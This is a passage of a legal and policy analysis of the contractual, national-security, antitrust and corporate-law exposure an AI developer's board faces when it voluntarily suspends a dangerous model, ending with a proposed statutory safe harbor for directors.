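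The continuity duties most likely to apply to an AI developer today come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. European supervisors can designate a technology supplier to these firms as a critical provider, inspect it and make recommendations. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

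Even a designated provider does not need permission to withdraw a product. The supervisors can impose daily penalties on it for refusing to hand over information or submit to an inspection, but not for halting a model.

DORA affects a halt mainly through contracts. When a technology service supports one of a bank's critical functions, the contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service for an adequate transition period. Suppose a bank uses the model to screen payments for fraud and its contract provides for a six-month transition. If the company switches off the model overnight, it probably breaches that clause, and the bank has to explain the interruption to its supervisor. The standard terms described earlier would protect the company much less in this case, because European law requires the bank to negotiate terms that are better for the bank.

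A company with such customers could let them keep restricted access to the model while they move to another supplier. That would be reasonable if the danger came from malicious members of the public, but not if the model itself might break into a bank's systems.

### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier with control

A government can also punish a supplier by refusing to buy from it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did this to Anthropic in 2026. The dispute was about restrictions on use, not a halt, but the government's reasoning would apply to any supplier that might switch off a model.

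Anthropic had been on good terms with the department, and in July 2025 it received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That autumn the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, which it did not believe Claude could perform safely.

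On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review a designation under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on the same day.

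The California court ruled first, on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, denied the company a fair hearing and exceeded its powers under the statute. The department had argued that Anthropic could interfere with its technology after installing it in military systems. By the time of the ruling it had backed away from this argument, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. She thought the government wanted to make an example of the company and did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

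On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority read "supply chain risk" to include the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

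Anthropic told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not use an old version forever. On this reasoning, a supplier's control over future models was enough to make it a risk, even if it could not alter or disable the copy the government already had.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute before her, which defines the risk more narrowly than the one before the appeals court. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had similarly argued to the appeals court three weeks earlier that the designations were separate actions under different laws. The judges did disagree about why the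 government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its opinions, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Further rulings are likely in both cases. Axios expected the government to appeal the California decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear its other case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open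 in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What the designation means for a company that might halt

A halt fits the majority's definition better than Anthropic's conduct did, because Anthropic only refused to permit two uses, while a company that suspends a model denies its function completely. The company could argue that it treated every customer alike and acted for safety, but neither point would help much if motive is irrelevant.

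Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case more persuasively, arguing that a military that relies on a model for critical work faces real uncertainty if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer supported the government in the Washington case, but a commander planning an operation has good reason to care whether the software will work next week, and a supplier with a published policy of withdrawing dangerous models might withdraw it.

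Under Henderson's narrower reading, most halts would be safe from a designation. She thought the statute covered intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. If the full court adopts her view, publicly suspending a product and giving the reasons should not justify a designation, because the company has deceived nobody. A secret change to the military's version still might.

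The company's penalty is lost business rather than a fine. The department cancelled its contracts, told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and stopped contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April, the judges nevertheless refused to suspend the designation during the case. They called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict.

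The effects can reach customers who are not involved in the military's own systems. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A manufacturer that sells a few parts to the Pentagon might decide keeping Claude is not worth the trouble.

The board in the 90-day example should therefore find out how much revenue comes from the government and its contractors, and add the possible loss to its cost estimate. It could also decide whether the halt needs to cover government copies. The military's version of Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not see into or switch off, so a supplier with a similar arrangement could suspend its commercial model and leave the government's running. If the supplier believed the government's copy was dangerous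 too, it could warn officials and help them replace it. Amodei repeatedly offered that kind of help during the dispute.

A designation would not by itself make the directors liable. The business judgment rule protects directors who misjudge how officials will react, as Disney's board arguably did in Florida. A shareholder would have a better argument if nobody had told the directors that the company had military customers.

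### Whether the government can compel a company to keep selling

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. Lin later pointed out that threatening to use the Act was hard to reconcile with calling the company a security risk, since using it would have meant treating the company as essential.

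The government appears never to have carried out the threat. It designated Anthropic as a risk instead, and the published court papers and news coverage do not describe any order under the Act.

It is unclear whether such an order could restart a halted model. Government regulations let a company reject a compulsory order for an item it does not supply. A developer that had withdrawn its model from every customer could argue that it no longer supplied the model, but officials could reply that the model still existed and the company could switch it on in an hour. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, so the company's lawyers would have to check whether they were still in force.

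If the government issued a valid order, the directors would have to comply, because willfully disobeying one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Act also protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply. Directors who resumed sales only because of such an order would have a strong answer to a shareholder who later blamed them for the consequences. Before resuming sales, they should put their safety concerns to the government in writing.

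### Halting alone and halting by agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that halts a model by itself has made no such agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a business is generally free to decide for itself whom it will deal with. Section 2 covers single companies, but only those that gain, keep or attempt to gain a monopoly by improper means. A developer that gives up 40% of its sales to competitors for three months is reducing its market share.

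A halt becomes very risky under competition law if two rivals agree to suspend similar models for 90 days. Their customers cannot switch from one to the other, so each company loses less business than it would by halting alone. This makes a joint halt attractive for safety, because neither company has to fear that the other will take its customers. But competition law exists to keep companies exposed to that risk, and courts have long treated agreements between rivals to reduce supply as among the most harmful.

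The companies would say they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings dangerous.

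The justices did not ask whether this prediction was correct. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was harmful. Cars, drugs and many other products can also injure people if manufacturers make them badly. He wrote that exempting every potentially dangerous product would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

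AI developers would have to distinguish their case from the engineers'. Engineers could compete on price and still design safe bridges, but the developers might say that no safe version of their model exists yet. They could also argue that a joint halt restricts a dangerous product and leaves them free to compete on everything else. This argument is stronger than the society's, but a judge could still reply that each company was free to halt alone, and that the law does not accept fear of losing customers to a competitor as a reason to halt jointly. No court appears to have considered a catastrophic danger of this kind.

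The 1978 decision leaves room for common safety standards. Stevens accepted that some professional rules can make competition work better, and courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against their harms. Two developers could probably join an open process to develop a test for dangerous capabilities, but they would take on more risk if they promised each other not to sell any model that failed it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that agreeing on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, and stressed the need for procedures that stop members with an economic interest in stifling competition from biasing the process.

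Plaintiffs can prove an agreement without a signed document. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager at a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices and other restrictions. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and they all adopted important parts of the plan. The Supreme Court held that accepting an invitation to act together and then doing so was enough to establish an agreement.

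Similar behaviour by competitors does not alone prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each company could have had its own reasons for doing so. If a research group published a serious flaw common to all large models and three developers suspended theirs the next day, the flaw would be an obvious innocent explanation.

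| What the company does | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Halts alone and announces it publicly | Very low |
| Halts after a rival has done so, without contacting the rival | Low |
| Sends rivals its test results so they can check their own models | Low, if nobody discusses sales plans |
| Asks lawmakers to require all developers to halt | Very low, because the law protects genuine petitions to government |
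| Announces that it will halt if its rivals do | Uncertain, and higher if they accept |
| Agrees with rivals to suspend similar models for 90 days | High |

An official's encouragement does not make an agreement between competitors lawful. In the 1930s, oil companies jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that government officials had known and approved of the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that this approval gave them no immunity, because immunity could come only through the procedure Congress had laid down. If a White House adviser asks three developers to suspend their models together, each should ask for a legally binding order or decide independently.

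AI companies can also talk to rivals unintentionally, because many of their rivals are also suppliers or shareholders. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns part of it, but also competes with it by selling Gemini. If Anthropic wanted to halt a model, it might need to tell Google that it would use less capacity. It should not ask whether Google planned to withdraw Gemini too, and it would be wise to decide on the halt before talking to Google.

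### The subscribers' suit against four developers

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Fortune reported that they want to represent all paying US subscribers to those services. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

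Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each agreed that day. The plaintiffs argue that it harms consumers when the chief rivals have an understanding that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce".

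The plaintiffs also trace the plan back to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement on slowing automated AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint quotes the statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs presumably want to show that the companies had a motive to act together because none of them wanted to slow down alone. But the statement also called on the government to support an international effort, and the law protects that kind of request.

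The plaintiffs argue that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing its own progress for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. Their theory would therefore not apply to the 90-day halt, as long as the board had decided on it independently.

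The September exchange looks somewhat like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, because Amodei made a proposal to his rivals and they publicly welcomed it. Amodei also saw the legal problem and suggested that the government mediate the discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption to start work. The plaintiffs can quote this as evidence that OpenAI was ready to act without one.

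However, the subscribers must show that the developers committed themselves to one another, and supporting an idea on social media is not a promise to carry it out. The film distributors went further by changing their contracts. The subscribers must also show that the agreement harmed them. A subscriber who pays the same price as before and still receives new models regularly would find it difficult to prove how much better those models would have been without the agreement.

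Anthropic's position that the whole industry should slow down together, which Mowshowitz found in its prospectus, makes commercial sense but could be used against it in a competition case. When a company says it will act only if its rivals do, and they all then act, plaintiffs can argue that each must have had some assurance from the others. A halt that does not depend on what rivals do carries much less risk.

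The court does not appear to have ruled in the suit as of early December 2026. If any of the subscription contracts require individual arbitration, the companies that wrote them may try to move those claims out of court before a judge considers the alleged agreement.

Damages could be large if a court ever found that developers had halted their models by agreement. If 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month during a joint 90-day halt and received a service worth 10% less, they would lose $60 million. American competition law triples damages, so the companies would owe $180 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of them. Business customers could bring far larger claims.

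A company can also face criminal fines under the Sherman Act, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors normally reserve such charges for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, so an open agreement about safety would be an unusual target. A director who approved such an agreement after the company's lawyers advised that it was illegal could still face a claim in Delaware for knowingly breaking the law.

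### Joint halts in Europe

American and European authorities have both objected to agreements that slowed technology down. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting the conspiracy. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

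Those companies were holding back an improvement that would have protected the public, while AI developers would be withholding something they thought might harm it. European law can take this difference into account more easily than American law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements, but exempts those with enough benefits, provided that consumers receive a fair share of them, the restrictions are necessary and plenty of competition remains.

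The Commission once approved a joint product withdrawal on this basis. In the late 1990s, manufacturers with more than 90% of European washing machine sales agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission exempted the agreement because, although it reduced choice and raised some prices, buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills and everyone would benefit from less pollution.

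Dutch energy companies had less success with a plan to close five old coal power stations together. In 2013 the country's competition authority concluded that customers would pay more for electricity and that the environmental benefits were too small to compensate them. The authority wanted to see that the benefits to consumers exceeded the costs, so an environmental aim alone was not enough.

AI developers who wanted to suspend dangerous models together in Europe would have to make a similar calculation. Preventing a catastrophe would easily justify 90 days without a few models, but the companies would need evidence of how likely the catastrophe was. They would also have to explain why each could not halt alone. The strongest explanation would be that customers would move to an equally dangerous model, leaving the public no safer. This would be more convincing if more developers joined the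 halt, but less competition would then remain.

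## Proposed legal protection for good-faith halts

AI companies have asked for legal protection mainly so they can talk to their rivals about slowing down. Hardly anyone has proposed protection for a board that halts a model unilaterally. Law reviews, think tanks and company statements contain very little on the subject, and there appears to be no bill in Congress or Delaware that would shield directors from shareholders who object to such a halt.

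No state could provide complete protection by itself. Delaware's legislature could change the rules for suits against directors, but it has no power over most customer contracts, and an exemption from the Sherman Act would normally have to come from Congress. A company would need several protections to be safe from every claim in the 90-day example.

### Protection after an accident

Several proposed AI safe harbors cover injuries rather than decisions to halt a product. A developer sued by someone its model harmed would avoid liability by showing that it had followed a recognised safety standard.

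The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims over errors their models make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them, if the developers publish certain technical documents. California's SB 813, from the same year, would have given developers a defence in injury suits if they held a certificate from a state-approved private body. Neither appears to have become law. Texas already has a narrower defence, which a company can use against the state's attorney general if it discovered a breach of the state's AI law through its own testing.

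None of these would help the board in the 90-day example against a claim by a shareholder or customer. They could even make a halt slightly less attractive, since a developer that meets the standard is protected whether or not it stops selling.

Bills on catastrophic risk have the same gap. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but it did not protect them from claims that might follow a shutdown. In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act. The lawmakers' summary, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), covers audits, incident reports and risk assessments, but apparently not protection for a company that withdraws a model.

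### The antitrust waiver

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

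Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar models, and they all resume once they meet set safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a high risk if they sign an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

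In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the narrow waiver Amodei requested would require governments only to permit safety talks between competitors, not to join them.

A waiver on those terms might protect the companies' discussion but not any agreement they reached. Two developers could compare test results without worrying, yet still face a claim if they agreed to suspend their models for 90 days. No government appears to have granted even this narrow waiver.

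The day after Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers suing the developers cite this as evidence of intent.

Altman is right about much safety work. OpenAI needs nobody's permission to stop by itself, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said a security breach had forced the company to pause model training. Amodei's caution is more justified when rivals promise each other to withdraw products.

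Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, not just conversations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that his company is winning the race. The leading company has the least to fear from a rule that slows every company down.

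In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. One recalled a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that, after the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case, officials could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber published selected anonymous answers and no count, so the panel is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

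### Guidance, letters and approved agreements

Until recently, companies could consult federal guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Biden administration withdrew them at the very end of its term. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines.

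The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbors for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center wanted more certainty for joint safety testing and standards. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) urged the authorities to keep treating exchanges of future output and innovation plans as "highly suspect", a category that would include most conversations about a joint halt. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare that guidance apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. In his June article, he added that new guidelines could define when a pause would qualify for the same treatment.

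Some U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts want the safe harbors in the 2000 antitrust guidelines restored, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt*. Restoring them would do little to protect a joint halt. They covered most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, but excluded any agreement of the kind that courts condemn automatically. The largest AI developers together probably hold more than 20%, and their agreement to halt would probably be of the excluded kind.

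A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed plan. In 2020 the department promised answers within seven days for projects responding to the pandemic, and soon cleared medical suppliers to work together on protective equipment. The letters normally take months, so developers would have to ask about a standing arrangement before any emergency.

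A favourable letter does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department can change its position. In 2015 it approved new patent rules at IEEE, an engineering standards body, but partly withdrew its support five years later. A letter would still be valuable to two developers who wanted to share a test while keeping their sales decisions separate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's commentary, Miller also argues that existing procedures leave more room for safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

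The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets companies make a voluntary agreement, supervised by the government, to help with national defence, which the Act defines broadly. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Participants then have a defence to competition claims, and also to contract claims if carrying out the agreement in an emergency was the main cause of the breach. The section has no expiry date, unlike most of the Act.

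Officials used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to take products off the market would be new and open to challenge. But the section shows that Congress has been willing to protect joint action in an emergency from competition and contract claims if the government supervises that action.

In 1998, Congress gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption for working together to fix computers that might fail at the start of 2000, but it excluded agreements to fix prices or output. An AI law modeled on that one would protect companies that exchange test results but leave a joint halt open to antitrust claims. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a July 2026 bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would similarly exempt the sharing of threat information. No other coverage appears to confirm the bill's terms.

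Companies in Europe cannot request a waiver. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards. The Commission can still give informal guidance, as it did in April 2020 when it sent medicine makers a letter of comfort about working together to prevent shortages in hospitals.

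### Amodei's outline for legislation

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) lists five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier of development. None gives legal protection to a company that voluntarily halts a model.

The outline could help by turning some choices into legal obligations. *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the government could use a defined procedure to block a training run as well as a release. Directors who obeyed such an order would have no business decision to defend, and Felstead argues that companies complying with a legal mandate are not conspiring. But a power to block training and releases might not cover a model already on sale, as in the 90-day example.

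Amodei also rejects safe harbors that would shield a company from liability for an accident because it complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoting Amodei: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." That position is compatible with protecting directors from suits by their own shareholders, since people injured by a model would keep all their claims.

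The outline is far from becoming law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and any bill would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait may lengthen over time. Parekh adds that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading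 that day. Investors evidently do not punish every sign of caution, but these measures only delay future models and do not withdraw a product that customers already pay for.

| Protection | Who would benefit | Claims covered | Main condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow antitrust waiver | AI companies discussing safety with rivals | Competition claims over the talks | Government permission | Requested, apparently not granted |
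| New antitrust guidance | Companies cooperating on safety research and tests | Mainly enforcement by the authorities | Limited cooperation in good faith | Public comments received, no new guidelines apparent |
| RISE Act and SB 813 | Developers whose models cause harm | Injury claims | Published documents or a certificate | Apparently not law |
| Amodei's legislative outline | Companies that the government orders to stop | None directly, but an order would help the defence | A government decision | Outline only |
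| Safe harbor from shareholder suits | Directors who halt a model alone | Breach of fiduciary duty | Nobody appears to have drafted one | No bill apparent |

### Constituency statutes and recall rules

More than 30 states, but not Delaware, have adopted constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many other states followed as local companies tried to resist hostile takeovers.

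Some state laws do more than let directors consider interests other than shareholders'. In Pennsylvania, directors do not have to treat any group's interests as dominant, so a board there could defend a halt for the public's sake more easily than an ordinary Delaware board. Nevada also lets directors weigh the interests of society. A Delaware company would have to reincorporate in another state to use these laws, but it could get clearer protection under section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation law by becoming a public benefit corporation.

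Permitting directors to halt a product may not be enough to change what boards do. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states with constituency statutes. The directors generally negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little for employees or communities. Selling a company differs from halting a model, but in both cases directors may have to give up shareholders' money to benefit other people.

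Recall law gives limited protection to companies that act early. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Fast Track programme is for companies that report a possible defect and are ready to start a recall within 20 working days. In return, the commission's staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous, a finding that injured customers might have used in court. A similar rule for AI could let a company suspend a model without an official finding that it was dangerous.

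Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also helps a company that withdraws a product after an accident. Suppose a model injures someone in May and the developer halts it in June. The injured person generally cannot use the halt to prove that the developer was negligent in May. But if the model returns in September and injures somebody else in October, the rule does not cover the June halt in that second person's lawsuit, because it came before the injury.

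These rules concern injured people and regulators. They do not protect a manufacturer's directors from shareholders who think the recall was a mistake, presumably because the business judgment rule has made that protection unnecessary.

### Clauses a company can adopt now

A company can give its directors some of this protection without new legislation by adopting an exculpation clause or becoming a public benefit corporation. An ordinary corporation could try to add to its charter a right to halt a product at shareholders' expense, but no court appears to have tested such a clause.

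A private company such as OpenAI could also ask its investors to promise in advance not to sue over a halt. In *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that sophisticated investors could make such a promise about a certain kind of sale of the company, although the promise would not protect directors who deliberately harmed them. A listed company could not realistically get this promise from everyone who buys its shares on an exchange.

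The customer contract is the easiest document to change. A suitable clause might read:

> The company may suspend a model if it reasonably believes that continued access could seriously harm anyone, including people who are not its customers. It will give as much notice as safety allows, refund prepaid fees for the suspended period, and let the customer cancel without charge if the suspension lasts more than 30 days.

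This would cover danger to the public, which Anthropic's current suspension clause covers poorly. A bank or hospital would probably also negotiate for a transition period, and European law may require one for some financial customers.

Compute suppliers could grant developers a right to postpone payment during a halt. On the earlier figures for Anthropic, about $17.4 billion falls due during the halt. Postponing a quarter of that for six months at 8% interest would keep $4.35 billion in the company for that time and cost about $170 million. Anthropic has enough cash not to need this, but the right to postpone could save a smaller developer from bankruptcy. Suppliers that have borrowed against the payments may refuse or charge much more.

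### A model safe harbor

A legislature that wanted to protect directors and officers could write the following conditions into its corporation law. They would owe no damages to the company or its shareholders for suspending an AI model already on sale if:

1. they honestly and reasonably believed that the model might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
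2. they relied on a written report of specific tests or incidents, which also set out the best evidence against a halt and any cheaper safeguards;
3. a majority of the directors with no interest in a competitor, and no other personal interest in the halt, approved it;
4. the suspension lasted no more than 90 days, unless the directors voted again on updated evidence;
5. the company announced the suspension and its general reason immediately, keeping back details that would help someone misuse the model;
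6. an independent evaluator reviewed the evidence within 30 days, and the board then voted on whether to continue.

An officer could switch the model off for up to seven days before the board met. During those days an honest belief would be enough for legal protection, because the officer might have to act before anyone could check the results.

The harm thresholds in the first condition come from California's SB 53. The protection would not cover agreements with competitors, false statements to investors, insider trading or claims by people the model had injured. The law should also provide that failing to meet a condition is not evidence against the directors, who could still rely on the business judgment rule. Otherwise a board that missed the 30-day review by a week might be worse off than if the protection had never existed.

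### The 90-day halt under the model clause

In the 90-day example, suppose the head of safety switches the model off on a Friday night. The following Thursday the board reads the test results, a memo from the three researchers who think the test is flawed, and an estimate of $6.6 billion in lost revenue. One of the nine directors owns part of a rival and leaves the room. The other eight vote for the halt, and they announce it because customers have already noticed that the model is off.

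The decision meets the conditions so far if the tests point to a danger on the scale the law requires. "A serious danger" might mean a model that could help to make a weapon, or one that breaks into computer systems and causes $10 million of damage. Halting the second model might be sensible, but the damage would be too small for the safe harbor to apply. A lower threshold would cover that halt, but would also make it easier for a company to claim protection when it halts a product over an ordinary fault.

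The safe harbor would most help directors of an ordinary corporation who recorded in the minutes that they expected no benefit to shareholders. It would remove the threat of damages for bad faith that such minutes create. It would also protect the head of safety, whom an exculpation clause might not cover. Directors of a public benefit corporation would gain much less, because section 365(b) already protects them. Amended section 144 would remain useful for a controlling shareholder who benefited from the halt.

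Customers would keep their claims, because the clause covers only suits by the company and its shareholders. A legislature could limit those claims too, but that would take away a right that some customers, such as a bank, might have paid extra for. The US Constitution also restricts states' power to impair existing contracts. A law that applied only to new contracts and let the parties opt out would avoid most of these objections, but it would add little, because the company could write a similar clause into its contracts itself.

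Several kinds of self-serving halt would fail the test. A controlling shareholder who used a halt to send customers to a private AI company could not rely on directors who depended on that shareholder. A company that was short of computing capacity and called its withdrawal a safety measure would have no specific test result to show the evaluator. A board that had real but weak evidence, and acted on it mainly because the model was losing money, might pass the test. That abuse would do shareholders little harm, since stopping an unprofitable product is usually in their interests.

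### Whether a new law is worth having

Critics of a safe harbor can point out that the business judgment rule already protects disinterested and informed directors. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue "at many points" for its mission, and there is no sign of a shareholder suit over it. A new law would mainly help directors who admit that they expect shareholders to gain nothing, and they can use the public benefit corporation (PBC) form instead.

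A badly drafted law could also do harm. If it covered joint halts without strict supervision, the largest developers could use safety to justify holding back products or dividing up markets. If it protected boards that halt but not boards that study the same evidence and keep selling, it might push directors to withdraw models that hospitals and security teams need, because after a disaster shareholders would ask why the board had turned down the protected option.

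Supporters reply that directors respond to the fear of being sued as well as the chance of losing. Delaware allowed exculpation clauses in 1986, after *Van Gorkom*, when insurance was becoming expensive and companies worried that good candidates would refuse to serve, even though few directors had paid damages. An AI company's board might similarly hesitate to halt a product because its lawyers cannot promise that a lawsuit would end quickly, especially if its insurance excludes claims about AI.

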